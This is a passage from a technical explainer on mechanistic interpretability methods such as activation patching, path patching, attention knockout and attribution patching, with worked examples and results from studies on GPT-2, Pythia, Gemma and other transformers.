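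*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) found a similar shift, but with larger effects at the positions in between. Garg and Beck trained a ten-layer attention-only model on number sequences, corrupted some of the numbers and restored states by position. At the lowest layer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an uncorrupted one. By layers 3 and 4, restoring an uncorrupted position had the larger effect, even when they left out the final position. Uncorrupted positions in the middle of the text had therefore picked up some of the difference, as relayed routes would require. Restoring the final position still had 17 times the effect of restoring the other uncorrupted ones. Five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters showed the same overall shift, at depths that varied with the task. The effects are measured as absolute changes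 in the right answer's logit, so a patch that lowers the logit counts as much as one that raises it.

### How the corruption and the measure shape the map

Adding noise to the embeddings, as causal tracing does, can disrupt more than the fact under study. Zhang and Nanda studied the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, these heads put 0.58 of their attention on that name. With noise added to the second-clause name, the heads split their attention almost evenly between the two names (0.26 to 0.21). When the names were swapped instead, they attended as strongly as before, but to the other name. Restoring the values of the heads that direct their attention recovered the full logit difference after a swap (1.04 on the normalised scale), but only about half (0.49) after noise. A low score under noise may therefore mean that the noise damaged the components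 that would have read the restored state.

How sharply the early site stands out depends on the measure too. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, five adjacent layers at a time, and compared the subject's last token with its middle tokens:

| Corruption | Ratio measured by probability | Ratio measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

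A ratio above 1 means a larger effect at the last token. Measured by logit difference, the last token's effect is barely larger in one case and smaller in the other. This weakens the claim that the subject's last token is special, though it doesn't refute Meng and colleagues' account of recall. Restoring several layers together also exaggerates peaks. With windows of three, five and ten layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects.

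Probability distorts the measured effect of a patch because it is exponential in the logits. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Probability also can't fall below zero, so if the corrupted run already gives the right name a probability of 0.03, a patch that harms the answer can lower it by at most 0.03 and may look harmless. The logit difference can mislead too, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately can reduce the wrong answer's lead and look like a partial restoration. Checking the two logits separately reveals this.

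Which word is corrupted also matters, because patching can detect only states that differ between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name-copying heads when they corrupted the name in the second clause. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead, they found all three with almost every method.

### Later components that compensate

A total effect includes the model's response to the edit, which can hide how much a component normally contributes. In a 7-billion-parameter model, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token of factual prompts with outputs from other prompts. A later attention layer then often promoted the original answer more strongly, while late MLPs that normally suppress it did so less. For middle layers, these reactions, known as self-repair, offset about 70% of the loss.

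Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found it for single heads in several model families and on ordinary text. They compute

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's lost contribution.

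Some of the compensation for a removed head, possibly 30%, involves no backup component. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, and the final normalisation then scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and the rescaling factor is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the rescaling raises to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 rather than 0.5.

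A large gap between the effects of restoring and corrupting a head suggests backup but doesn't prove it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined four known backup heads with such a gap, and three had about the same effect whether or not the main name-copying heads were working.

Self-repair is harder to detect when the edit is at an earlier position. The formula compares an edit's total effect with its direct effect at the output position, and an edit at an earlier position has no direct effect there. A researcher can instead freeze the later components and check whether the effect grows, as Kamath and colleagues did with attention patterns in the "Aunt Sally" experiment.

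### When no single position is enough

The result of patching a single position can depend heavily on the set-up, as experiments on TabPFN-2.5 show. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer, though not a left-to-right language model, that predicts a missing column in a table. It takes labelled rows as examples, along with the rows to predict, and answers in one forward pass. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave it rows that followed the rule y = a·b + c and restored the output of one attention module at one position at a time. With one row to predict and 265 positions in the sequence, restoring the position that holds the row's unknown label recovered 100% of the prediction, and restoring any other position recovered almost nothing. With 64 rows to predict and 328 positions, restoring a single position never recovered the result.

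Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to averaging. Each added row has its own position, and if each prediction depends mainly on its own row's position, restoring one position can recover only about 1/64 of an average over 64 predictions. The gap between the clean and corrupted averages was also very small, which makes any score divided by it unreliable. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how the model computes any one prediction.

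They also patched by column, restoring one group of features in all rows at once. When they corrupted b, restoring b's group recovered more than 100% in the first five layers. By layer 13, restoring the label's group had the larger effect, and at the last layer it recovered about 100%. The "John and Mary" map shows the same shift. On a harder task, in which the answer was the square of the sum of 50 features, restoring any one group recovered little at any layer. The sum depends on many groups at once, so restoring one leaves most of the computation corrupted.

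In contrast, restoring the whole residual stream at one layer recovered about 100% at every layer on the simpler task. Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's representation is highly distributed, but the result would be the same for any representation, because once every position holds its clean state, nothing from the corrupted run remains to affect later layers.

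## Path patching: following a change from sender to receiver

Path patching lets a change travel only along chosen routes, whereas an ordinary patch measures the effect of all routes together. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* to find out which attention heads in GPT-2 small pass information to which others. The researcher picks a sender, usually one attention head at one position, and one or more receivers. A receiver is the query, key or value of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream.

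### Four forward passes

Path patching needs two prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" as the original prompt. The second prompt has three unrelated names in the same places, so no name repeats and there is no right answer.

1. The model processes the new prompt, and the researcher stores all activations.
2. The model processes the original prompt, and the researcher stores those activations too.
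3. The model processes the original prompt again. The researcher replaces the sender's output with its output from pass 1 and freezes all other attention heads at their outputs from pass 2. The researcher then records what the receivers' queries, keys or values would have been.
4. The model processes the original prompt a last time, with only the receivers' values from pass 3 patched in. Everything after the receivers runs normally.

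The score is the change in logit difference between pass 2 and pass 4, averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. The patch breaks a working run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising.

In pass 3, the MLPs and layer norms recompute their outputs from the changed residual stream. A "direct" effect in this method can therefore pass through the residual stream and any MLPs, but not through a third attention head. McGrath and colleagues also freeze the MLPs when measuring direct effects, so their result for the same head can differ. The MLPs matter on this task. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all MLPs after the first with averages, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1.

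The restriction also applies only between sender and receiver. In pass 4, the receivers' changed outputs can spread by every remaining route, so the score measures the total effect from the receivers onwards. Some later versions drop the restriction altogether. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes corrupting one head, saving the resulting activation of a later head, and patching that activation into a fresh run. If nothing else is frozen in the first run, the score also includes effects that pass through heads between the two.

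### Which positions a change can reach

All other heads are frozen in pass 3, so the sender's change stays at the position where the sender writes. The change can reach a later position only through a receiver's keys or values, and it can change a receiver's query only if the sender writes at the receiver's own position. A head that writes at the second "John" has no direct effect on the logits at "to", and the same is true of any edit at an earlier position.

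The same procedure works for an edit to the residual stream, with the edit taking the sender's place. Patching only the recorded keys at the source position isolates the key route through the chosen heads, and patching only the values isolates the value route. All later positions share those keys and values, so pass 4 changes what the receiving head writes at every position that attends to the source. To measure the effect at only one of those positions, a researcher has to patch the head's output at that position instead.

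Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, base their method on this distinction. Their prompts put a rabbit in Box R and a sock in Box S, swap the contents, and ask what Box R contains. "V-patching" changes the value that a receiver reads at an earlier position, and "Q-patching" changes the query at the receiver's own position. They alternated between the two to trace the answer back from the last token through groups of heads at the swap and the box names. When they replaced every other head's output with an average, 38 of Gemma2-9B's 672 heads picked the right object 89% of the time. The full model scored 100%, and random sets of 38 heads scored 34%.

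They also swapped the attention patterns of one of these groups of heads between prompts to see what the group does. When the two prompts called for reading different positions, the swap raised the logit of the object at the other position by 6.79. When only the objects' names differed, it raised the logit of the other prompt's object by 0.26. These heads determine which position the model reads, and the model gets the object from that position.

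### From the repeated name to the final token

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits in GPT-2 small, first testing each head at "to" as a sender with the logits as receiver. Only a few late heads had much effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, both numbers counted from zero) lowered the logit difference most. These are the name-copying heads, which Wang and colleagues call "name movers". Given the model's state at a name, their output ranked that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference, because these two heads lower the logits of the names they attend to.

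Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". They used the name movers' queries at "to" as receivers, and four heads in layers 7 and 8 stood out. These heads put about half their attention on the second "John". When the researchers patched the path from all four heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The four heads normally suppress attention to the repeated name, so the paper calls them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

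Two more steps back complete the circuit:

| Sender heads | Write at | Attend to | Main receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" | keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at "and" |
| 5.5, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" | values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" |
| 0.1, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads at the second "John" |
| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | queries of the name movers at "to" |
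| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | logits |

Information about the first "John" therefore reaches the end of the prompt indirectly, either through "and" and then the second "John" or through the second "John" alone. There it changes a query, so the model attends more to "Mary" although nothing at "Mary" has changed. This effect is the δq·k term from the account of attention scores. The "John and Mary" map doesn't show the early part of the route because its two prompts differed only in the second clause.

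To find out what the S-inhibition heads send, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all four with outputs from prompts that reversed the order of the first two names, the identity of the repeated name, or both. This was ordinary activation patching, so it measured total effects. The logit difference was 3.55 before patching. It fell to −0.99 when they reversed the position information, to 1.77 when they reversed the name information, and to −3.16 when they reversed both. Reversing the position information therefore had more than twice the effect of reversing the name information.

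That information comes from the heads at the second "John". Altering the position information in their outputs lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as altering it in the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the names but not the positions had less than 8% of that effect.

The circuit has 26 heads, including some minor ones. With the outputs of all other heads replaced by averages over three-name prompts, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, but it is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit's logit difference diverge from the model's, and found sets that left a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference. Self-repair makes a complete circuit harder to find. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over.

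Other studies have found the same main structure. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium and found the same kinds of heads. They then traced a task in which the model must name the colour of one of several objects, and found that the two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads. The tasks differed most in the signal to the name movers' queries, which indicates the word to copy on the colour task and the word to avoid on the name task. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recovered heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small with plain patching of each head at the last token. Few heads come after these three, so their total effects have few ways to differ from their direct effects.

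A low path score can also rule out a relay between two heads. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) studied two heads in Pythia-1B that push the model towards misleading labels in its examples. The path from the earlier head to the later one carried only 1.6% of the effect, so the two evidently work in parallel. A high score is harder to interpret, because the path may also carry the effects of many other heads. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies how cues in a prompt sway multiple-choice answers, froze a set of "writer" heads to test whether they pass on the effect of certain "reader" heads. They did, but in a control, freezing the writers also removed about 70% of the effect of three randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so the path isn't specific to the readers.

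### Testing a set of paths at once

Wang and colleagues' method tests one link at a time. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) generalises it to test a hypothesis about which complete paths from input to output matter, however many there are. The test gives these paths the original prompt and all others a counterfactual prompt, then checks whether the output stays the same.

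To do this, they rewrite the computation so that each path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers and residual connections computes

y = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

and has four paths, one for each x:

y = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input. The output is 12 on the original input of 1 and 0 on the counterfactual input of 0. Setting only x₃ to 0 tests the hypothesis that the path through both layers doesn't matter. The output drops to 4, so the hypothesis leaves 8 of the 12 unexplained. Setting only x₂ to 0 leaves 5 unexplained, and setting both to 0 leaves 9, which is less than 8 + 5 = 13. Paths that meet in a nonlinear component interact, just as the key and value routes do, so their separate scores don't sum to their combined effect either.

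Over many pairs of prompts, the measure is

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

A hypothesis that says no path matters scores 0%, and one that lists every path scores 100%. A bad hypothesis can score below zero.

The measure tests whether the listed paths suffice, so it can miss other paths the model uses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. Any list that contains a majority of the components fully explains the result, even though the remaining components do the same work.

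### The induction-head experiment

"Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching" applies the test to induction heads, which continue repeated text. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head attends from the second "N" to the "athan" that followed the first one, and copies it. The standard explanation needs two layers. In the first layer, a previous-token head writes at "athan" that the token before it was "N". In the second layer, the induction head's key at "athan" carries this information and matches the query from the current "N". Information about the first "N" therefore reaches the second "N" through "athan".

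The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. One head in the first layer mostly attends to the previous token, and two heads in the second layer, 1.5 and 1.6, behave like induction heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues ran the model on 100,000 passages of web text and compared the loss on each token with and without the patch. A score of 0% corresponds to the claim that the two induction heads do not matter. The patch that tests this claim changes the loss by an average of 0.702 per token.

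The standard explanation makes a claim about each of the heads' three inputs. Tested alone, with the other two inputs left intact, the claim about values scored 64.1%, the one about queries 48.7% and the one about keys 53.3%. Tested together they scored only 28.2%. The researchers then added paths in stages:

| Hypothesis | What it adds or changes | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | The standard explanation | 28.2% |
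| Positional | First-layer heads may reprocess the token at their own position; keys may use only the token just before, through any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Long | Keys and queries may use several recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Final | Keys for head 1.5 may also use the identity of the token being copied | 73.5% |

The gain from the third row means that the heads match more than one token. After "A B C … A B", information about both A and B helps find C. The last row reflects head 1.5's tendency to also promote words that often recur, such as proper names, whether or not the preceding words match. Before this behaviour was included, the average unexplained loss was 0.22 on tokens where induction helps but 0.78 on less common words that had already appeared.

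The relay in the textbook account does occur, but alone it explains little more than a quarter of what these two heads do on ordinary text. The final hypothesis still leaves a quarter unexplained, even though this model is far simpler than GPT-2 small.

### The number of paths

In GPT-2 small, testing all 144 heads as senders for one set of receivers takes up to 288 forward passes per pair of prompts, plus the two that store activations. One such step takes little compute, but the total grows because each newly found group of heads becomes the next set of receivers, at every position where those heads read, and because the number of complete paths grows exponentially with depth. Working backwards keeps the search manageable, but it finds only heads that affect something already in the circuit.

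Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, reduce the compute needed for path patching by first discarding heads that seem irrelevant. They score heads using weights and activations, both with and without a comparison between the two prompts. This scoring takes little compute and removes 56% of heads on average. Path patching on the rest is 60 to 93% faster, and they ran it on models up to Qwen2.5-7B. But averaged over models, the method recovered only 52 to 78% of the heads that full path patching found, depending on the task. The smaller circuits often performed nearly as well, which suggests that several different sets of heads can account for the same behaviour.

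Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, go the other way and isolate single paths all the way to the logits. If a path runs through components a, b and c, they compute the change that each passes on:

Δb = f_b(x_b + Δa) − f_b(x_b)

Δc = f_c(x_c + Δb) − f_c(x_c)

Here x_b is the normal input of b, and Δa is the change in the output of a. Only the components on the path respond, so the score excludes the many other routes that become active in pass 4 of the original method. The search starts at the logits and extends a partial path backwards only while the path's score stays above a threshold.

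On the name task in GPT-2 small, this search found 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of the links between them. On a benchmark that measures the distance between a circuit and the full model, it scored 0.02, level with the best methods (a random circuit scored 0.75). On Qwen-2.5 it scored 0.57, only slightly better than random at 0.72, while the best method scored 0.01. Brunello and colleagues think the search found too few links in the larger model. Lowering the threshold would find more, but the computation needed grows exponentially. The search also assumes that a longer path can't contribute more than the partial path it extends. This assumption can fail when a component receives +5 from one source and −5 from another, because the component's own score is near zero and the search would drop both.

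### Mixed states

In pass 3, one head's output comes from one prompt and the other heads' outputs come from another. At the token "to", a name mover may write "Anna" into a residual stream that otherwise contains information about Mary and John. No prompt would produce exactly this state, and later components may respond to it in ways they never do in normal use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove in a simple case that combining parts of natural states can produce a state outside the natural range. If the natural states fill a disc of radius r, a state that takes its first coordinate from one natural state and its second from another can lie up to 1.41r from the centre. Path patching mixes the terms of a sum rather than coordinates, but it has the same problem whenever those terms normally vary together.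 Leaving the natural range is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but if the unusual state activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, the patch can produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

A small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions may show the effect. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a direct effect of +4.25 for one first-layer head but −1.13 to −2.95 for three heads in the next layer. It attributes the negative scores to an inconsistent state, created by transplanting one of the three outputs without the first head's signal, which they need to make sense. That is plausible, but a negative score can also mean that a head works against the answer, as head 10.7 does in GPT-2 small.

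*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tests how often patches succeed through the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen first planted hidden pathways in language models that were inactive on ordinary test prompts but that an intervention could activate. They then looked for similar behaviour in unmodified models by holding later neurons within their normal ranges and checking whether the patched answer survived. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one method on one task, but that method was designed to search for a direction to patch outside those that normally carry the answer.

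These results are fairly reassuring for ordinary patches in small models, but less so for path patching, which Liu and Chen did not test. Path patching combines two runs within a single state, while a full activation patch inserts a state that the model produced on a real prompt. Liu and Chen's check was also unreliable when each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual, as tends to happen in path patching.

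The choice of counterfactual can limit how unrealistic the patched activations become. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues feed the same counterfactual prompt to all the paths they consider unimportant. If three components compute the same thing and a later one averages their outputs, the average then matches what a real prompt would produce. It generally would not match if each component received a different prompt.

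### The prompt pair

As with an ordinary patch, the score depends on how the two runs differ. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared two kinds of corruption on prompts of the form "The organization estimates that 40-", where GPT-2 small usually continues with a larger number. When they added noise to the number's embedding, corrupting either head 5.6 or head 6.1 lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88% to about 83%. When they swapped in a different number instead, the probability stayed at 88%. Both results are correct, but they measure the effects of removing different information. These heads probably help recognise that the token is a number, which stays true when one number replaces another.

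The choice of measure also affects which heads path patching identifies. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) traced separate circuits for an object mentioned in a box's initial description and for one put there later by changing only which object's probability it used to score the heads.

A circuit found on one kind of prompt may not fully describe what the model does on another. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to their prompts that mentioned "Mary" again, so that both names were repeated. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. A circuit that suppresses repeated names would produce roughly this result. But the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that did not appear in either of the original sets of prompts and that the circuit does not describe.

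Path patching also needs prompts that align token by token, which is rare in natural text. Wang and colleagues used only single-token names, and Merullo and colleagues rewrote their colour task so that every prompt had the same length.

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, relaxes the requirement by matching positions by role. The models see groups of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeats either the first or the second, and must complete a new group. Wessel copied the outputs of selected heads from a prompt with ten examples into one with a single example, from last position to last position and from an example's third token to an example's third token. On the rule that repeats the first token, this raised Gemma 2-2B's accuracy from 17% to 88%, while patching random heads gave 9%. With no examples in the target prompt, accuracy rose from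 1% to 56%, but Wessel could not test the heads that write at the examples' third tokens, because those positions did not exist in the prompt.

Every other head ran normally in these experiments, so the scores measure total effects and do not isolate individual paths. Wessel tested one route differently, by adding a steering vector built from the average outputs of 29 heads to the last position of a prompt without examples. This raised accuracy from 1% to 86%. Removing the outputs of nine later heads that retrieve the answer token cut accuracy to 13%. The vector's effect evidently depends on those heads, but so might any correct answer on this task. Patching only the vector's change to those heads' queries would show how much of its effect passes through those queries.

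## Cutting, holding and scoring connections between positions

Path patching follows a change from one attention head to another. To find which token positions an edit passes through, a researcher can stop one position from attending to another, hold the positions in between at the values they have without the edit, or use a gradient to estimate the importance of every connection at once.

### Attention knockout

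Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed attention knockout. To stop position i from reading position s in some layer, they add minus infinity to the score between the two in every head, just as the causal mask does for future positions. The attention weight becomes exactly zero, so neither the key nor the value at s can affect i in that layer. (Their "source position" is the one that reads, not the one it reads from.)

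The experiment used about 1,200 factual prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. For example, "Beats Music is owned by" should be completed with "Apple". The experiment blocked the last position from reading either the subject ("Beats Music") or the other words in a band of neighbouring layers, and repeated this with the band at different depths in the model. The band covered 9 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers and 5 of GPT-J's 28.

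Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to read what is being asked first and the subject afterwards. By then, the state at the subject's last token contains a lot of information about the subject. When Geva and colleagues converted that state into scores over the vocabulary, close to half of the 50 top-scoring tokens were words from Wikipedia passages about the subject.

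Causal tracing finds states that are enough to restore an answer, whereas knockout finds the layers in which one position needs to attend to another. But this experiment blocked only the last position from attending to the subject. In "Beats Music is owned by", the positions of "is owned" can also attend to the subject and pass that information on, so the 60% doesn't measure everything the subject contributes.

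Knockout also removes more than an edit. If s had attention weight a and value vₛ, and the other positions have a weighted mean value of μ, blocking s changes the head's output by

a·(μ − vₛ)

because the softmax hands the weight of s to the other positions. In the earlier worked example, a head has weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 on values of 0, 1 and 0. Position 1 adds nothing to the output of 0.50, yet blocking it raises the output to 0.67. The side effect is largest at an attention sink. If a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token, blocking that token multiplies every other weight by five.

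For this reason, a researcher who wants to know how much of an edit's effect needs a connection has to run the model with the block in place both with and without the edit:

effect under the block = Y(edit, block) − Y(no edit, block)

Comparing a blocked run with an unblocked one would mix the edit's effect with the damage that the block does by itself.

### Blocking every reader or only the last one

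*Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) compares a one-step route with the relays around it in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions about one image and added five irrelevant images. An answer counted as correct only if the model chose the right option in every rotation of the answer options. Adding the irrelevant images made 2,323 previously correct answers wrong, while another 4,118 stayed correct.

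The text comes after all the images, and the last position produces the answer. In layers 9 to 17 of 28 (counting from zero), Huynh and colleagues blocked different sets of positions from reading the irrelevant images:

| Positions that can't read the irrelevant images | Broken answers repaired | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| All positions outside those images | 56% | 5% |
| All text after the images | 47% | 5% |
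| The last position only | 3% | 2% |

Most of the interference evidently passes through the text. The question tokens attend to the irrelevant images, and the last position attends to the question tokens, so blocking only the last position would have made the images seem unimportant. Consistent with this, the last position gave more than 90% of its attention to text on average, and in layer 14 it gave 46% to the question alone.

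However, the 3% is the gain from blocking the one-step route while the relays stay open. It doesn't measure that route's share of the effect, because an answer that either route can spoil on its own would stay spoiled. Blocking all the text except the last position would show how much damage the one-step route can do by itself.

Huynh and colleagues also tried a mask from earlier work that stops every image, including the relevant one, from attending to anything before it. It repaired 10% of the broken answers and ruined 57% of the correct ones. The mask also cuts the images off from the attention sink at the start of the prompt, so some of this damage may have little to do with blocking information between images.

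Cutting two routes can even do less harm than cutting one. Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, applied knockout to π0.5, which controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. On a set of ten tasks called LIBERO-10, they got these success rates over 200 attempts each:

| Blocked connection, in all layers | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| Between images and text while the model processes its input | 0% |
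| From text to the robot's actions | 39% |
| Both | 71.5% |

With both connections blocked, the instruction has little or no way to influence the actions, yet the robot usually succeeds, presumably because the scene shows which task it faces. The robot therefore doesn't need the information carried by the attention blocked in the second row, where it scored 0%. It more likely failed there because text tokens that can't read the images end up in states the model never normally produces, and the robot does worse with those states than with no text at all. On the other three sets of tasks that Shi and colleagues tested, blocking both connections was worse than blocking either one alone.

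### Holding the positions in between

Position-restricted patching leaves the attention connections open. The researcher edits the state at the source position and holds chosen intermediate positions fixed, overwriting their states at each layer above the edit with those from an unedited run. Later positions can still attend to the held positions, but the edit can't spread through them. If the researcher holds every position between the source and the reading position, the edit can reach the reading position only through direct attention to the source.

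A toy model with four positions and two attention layers shows how this differs from knockout. Each hidden state is a single number, heads copy the numbers they read, and the edit doesn't change any attention scores.

- Position 1 is an attention sink and always holds 0.
- Position 2 is the source. It holds 2, and the edit adds 10.
- Position 3 is the relay. It starts at 0, and in the lower layer it gives half its attention to the source and half to the sink.
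- Position 4 is the reading position. In the lower layer it attends only to the sink. In the upper layer it gives 0.2 of its attention to the source, 0.6 to the relay and 0.2 to the sink.

The source attends only to the sink. Without the edit, the relay receives 0.5 × 2 = 1, and position 4 receives 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1. With the edit, the relay receives 0.5 × 12 = 6, and position 4 receives 0.2 × 12 + 0.6 × 6 = 6. The total effect on position 4 is 5, of which 2 comes directly from the source and 3 comes through the relay.

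| Intervention | Output without edit | Output with edit | Effect of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Hold the relay at 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Knock out attention from position 4 to the source | 0.75 | 4.5 | 3.75 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Let position 4 read the source's unedited key and value | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Holding the relay gives the exact one-step effect. Knockout should leave the relayed effect of 3 but gives 3.75, because the softmax raises the relay's weight from 0.6 to 0.75 when the source is removed. Comparing the two edited runs, 6 and 4.5, would also give the wrong one-step effect, 1.5 instead of 2. Combining knockout with holding the relay gives 0, which is a useful check that no route remains open.

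The last row avoids the distortion because position 4 still attends to the source but uses the key and value from the unedited run, while the relay uses the edited ones. This is path patching applied to a pair of positions, and it gives the relayed effect of 3.

The two effects sum to 5 only because the toy model is linear. In a real model, the two routes can interact, as the key and value routes do. Holding positions also creates mixed states, as path patching does.

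### Why one block is easy to bypass

In the toy model, blocking position 4 from reading the source in the lower layer alone has no effect at all, because position 4 reads the source in the upper layer. Real models offer far more ways around a block. Of the 92,378 routes in the earlier example with ten layers and a distance of ten tokens, this is how many remain after different interventions:

| What the researcher closes | Routes left |
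|---|---|
| Attention from the reading position to the source, in one layer | 92,377 |
| The same attention, in all ten layers | 92,368 |
| One position in between, held in all layers | 48,620 |
| All attention between positions, in one layer | 43,758 |
| All nine positions in between, held in all layers | 10 |

Routes differ greatly in how much information they carry, so these counts don't predict effect sizes. But if a knockout has little effect, the information may have taken another route. Holding a position in only one layer has the same weakness, since attention can bring the edit into that position again in the next layer.

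Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, study a model that has no attention layers and passes information between positions through a convolution and a recurrent state. They point out that if a method blocks connections between positions in only some layers, an open layer can move information from two tokens into the same position, where a later layer can combine it without reading any other position.

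They therefore started with all 48 layers closed to task-relevant information from other positions, by giving the parts that mix positions inputs from a corrupted prompt. They then reopened layers one at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, until the model got about 90% of the name-completion task right. Layers 15 and 39 were in every resulting set of reopened layers. Layer 0 was in only 18% of them, although removing its output badly damaged the model. Layer 0 evidently contributes to this task mainly through processing within each position.

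The method still finds only one sufficient set of layers. It adds the best layer at each step, so it can miss a pair of layers that helps only when both are open. A closed layer can also still pass on anything the two prompts have in common.

### Scoring every connection with a gradient

Testing connections one at a time is slow, since any of GPT-2 small's 144 heads could connect any of the 4,950 pairs of positions in a 100-token prompt. Attribution patching, the faster method that Nanda described, replaces the separate runs with a linear estimate. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the usual formula for a component's score:

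score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · (gradient of the output measure)

The gradient is the rate at which the output measure changes with each entry of the activation. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass are enough to score all the components. Edge attribution patching scores connections similarly, by multiplying the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input.

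The estimate is poor when the gradient changes a lot between the clean and corrupted activations, as it can with attention weights. The edit described earlier raises a weight from 0.002 to 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a rise of only 0.012.

A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts; *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses five steps. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) instead corrects for curvature, which in its simplest form doubles the number of backward passes. Its theory predicts that the gradient method will have large errors on the "John and Mary" task in Pythia-410M but small ones in GPT-2, so a method that works in one model may not work in another.

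Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, extended edge attribution patching to connections between positions. (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had already used a positional version on Mamba.) For each head, each reading position i and each position j that it can read, the method computes three scores:

- For the value score, it replaces the value at j with the one from the corrupted prompt.
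- For the key score, it replaces the key at j.
- For the query score, it replaces the query at i, but only where that query meets the key at j.

In each case it recomputes the head's output at i, softmax included, and multiplies the change by the gradient of the output measure:

score = (new head output − old head output) · (gradient at the head's output)

The method uses a linear estimate only for the step from the head's output to the end of the model, so it would capture the full jump from 0.002 to 0.5 in the example above.

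The value and key scores correspond to the value and key routes of an edit. In the worked example of a single head, they are 0.5 and −0.1 times the gradient, and neither includes the joint effect of 0.3. The query scores also miss joint effects, because a changed query in a real edit alters the attention scores of all earlier positions at once and the softmax normalizes them together, while this method changes one attention score at a time.

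#### Prompts of different length

Position 7 may be a name in one prompt and a verb in the next, so averaging scores by position number makes sense only if all the prompts follow one template. Haklay and colleagues instead divide each prompt into spans with the same roles in the same order. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", "war" is the subject, and in another prompt "Black Plague" can fill that role with two or more tokens. The score of a connection between two spans is

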